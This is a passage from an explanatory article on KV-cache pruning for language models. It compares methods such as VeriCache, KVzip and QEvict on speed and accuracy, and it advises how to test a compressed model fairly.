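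On long contexts, VeriCache generated 1.9 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as the full cache, for example 256 instead of 102 with Llama-70B. Unchecked pruning can be faster. In the tool-call tests, VeriCache reached at least 59 percent of the speed of the fastest KVzip setting while matching the full cache's accuracy. With Llama-70B, KVzip's accuracy fell to about 31 percent of the full cache's even at its mildest setting. VeriCache's speedup over the full cache also depends on how scarce fast memory is. It was 1.6 times for an 8-billion-parameter model, which left plenty of room for full caches, and 2.7 times for a 32-billion-parameter one.

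Since VeriCache reproduces the full cache's output, it also reproduces the full cache's mistakes and gives up any benefit from deleting distracting text.

### What to ask of a compressed model

A pruned model's average score should first be compared with that of the same model, unpruned and running in the same software. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with its full cache under two common implementations of attention, and it scored 0.897 with one and 0.611 with the other. This gap is larger than most of the differences they found between pruning methods and simple rules. Their test prompts were also too long for Google's Gemma-2 model, which scored zero on 7 of 13 tasks even without pruning.

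The comparison should include proof that the intended pruning took place. KVDiagnosis had to drop PyramidKV because the software had silently run SnapKV in its place, an error that came to light because all 7,800 pairs of outputs were identical. The averages alone might have suggested that the two methods were equally good.

A user also needs to know how many right answers the pruned model lost, and out of how many, because a small test can't rule out rare failures. With TOVA or Ada-KV keeping three quarters of the cache, the model still correctly answered all 59 Qasper questions that it got right with the full cache. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 questions without a failure, and they should resemble the user's own work.

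A pruned model can get a high overall score on a prompt with ten instructions while ignoring the same instruction every time, and that instruction may be a safety rule. Tests therefore need to check each instruction separately and put the instructions in more than one order.

For long outputs, a test should generate as much text as the user needs and apply a strict check, such as whether the code runs. Answer length also matters, because a longer answer can cancel out the time that compression saves on each token. Gao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to 1,000 real chat prompts with and without compression. Depending on the method, 21 to 27 percent of the compressed replies were at least one and a half times as long as the uncompressed ones, and 7 to 17 percent were at most half as long. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the model picks its words at random.

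Finally, a user should ask whether the system can recover a deleted entry. QEvict allows partial recovery by dividing older text into short stretches and storing the most important at full precision and the next most important at 2 bits per number. It deletes the rest. In a short test with Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth of the cache, plain deletion removed entries that would have received 64.8 percent of the full cache's attention. Adding the low-precision tier reduced this to 35.7 percent with the same amount of memory. A stretch stored at 2 bits can return to full-precision storage if it becomes important again, but the rounding errors remain. If a system has deleted an entry and kept no copy elsewhere, the model can recover it only by reading the original text again.
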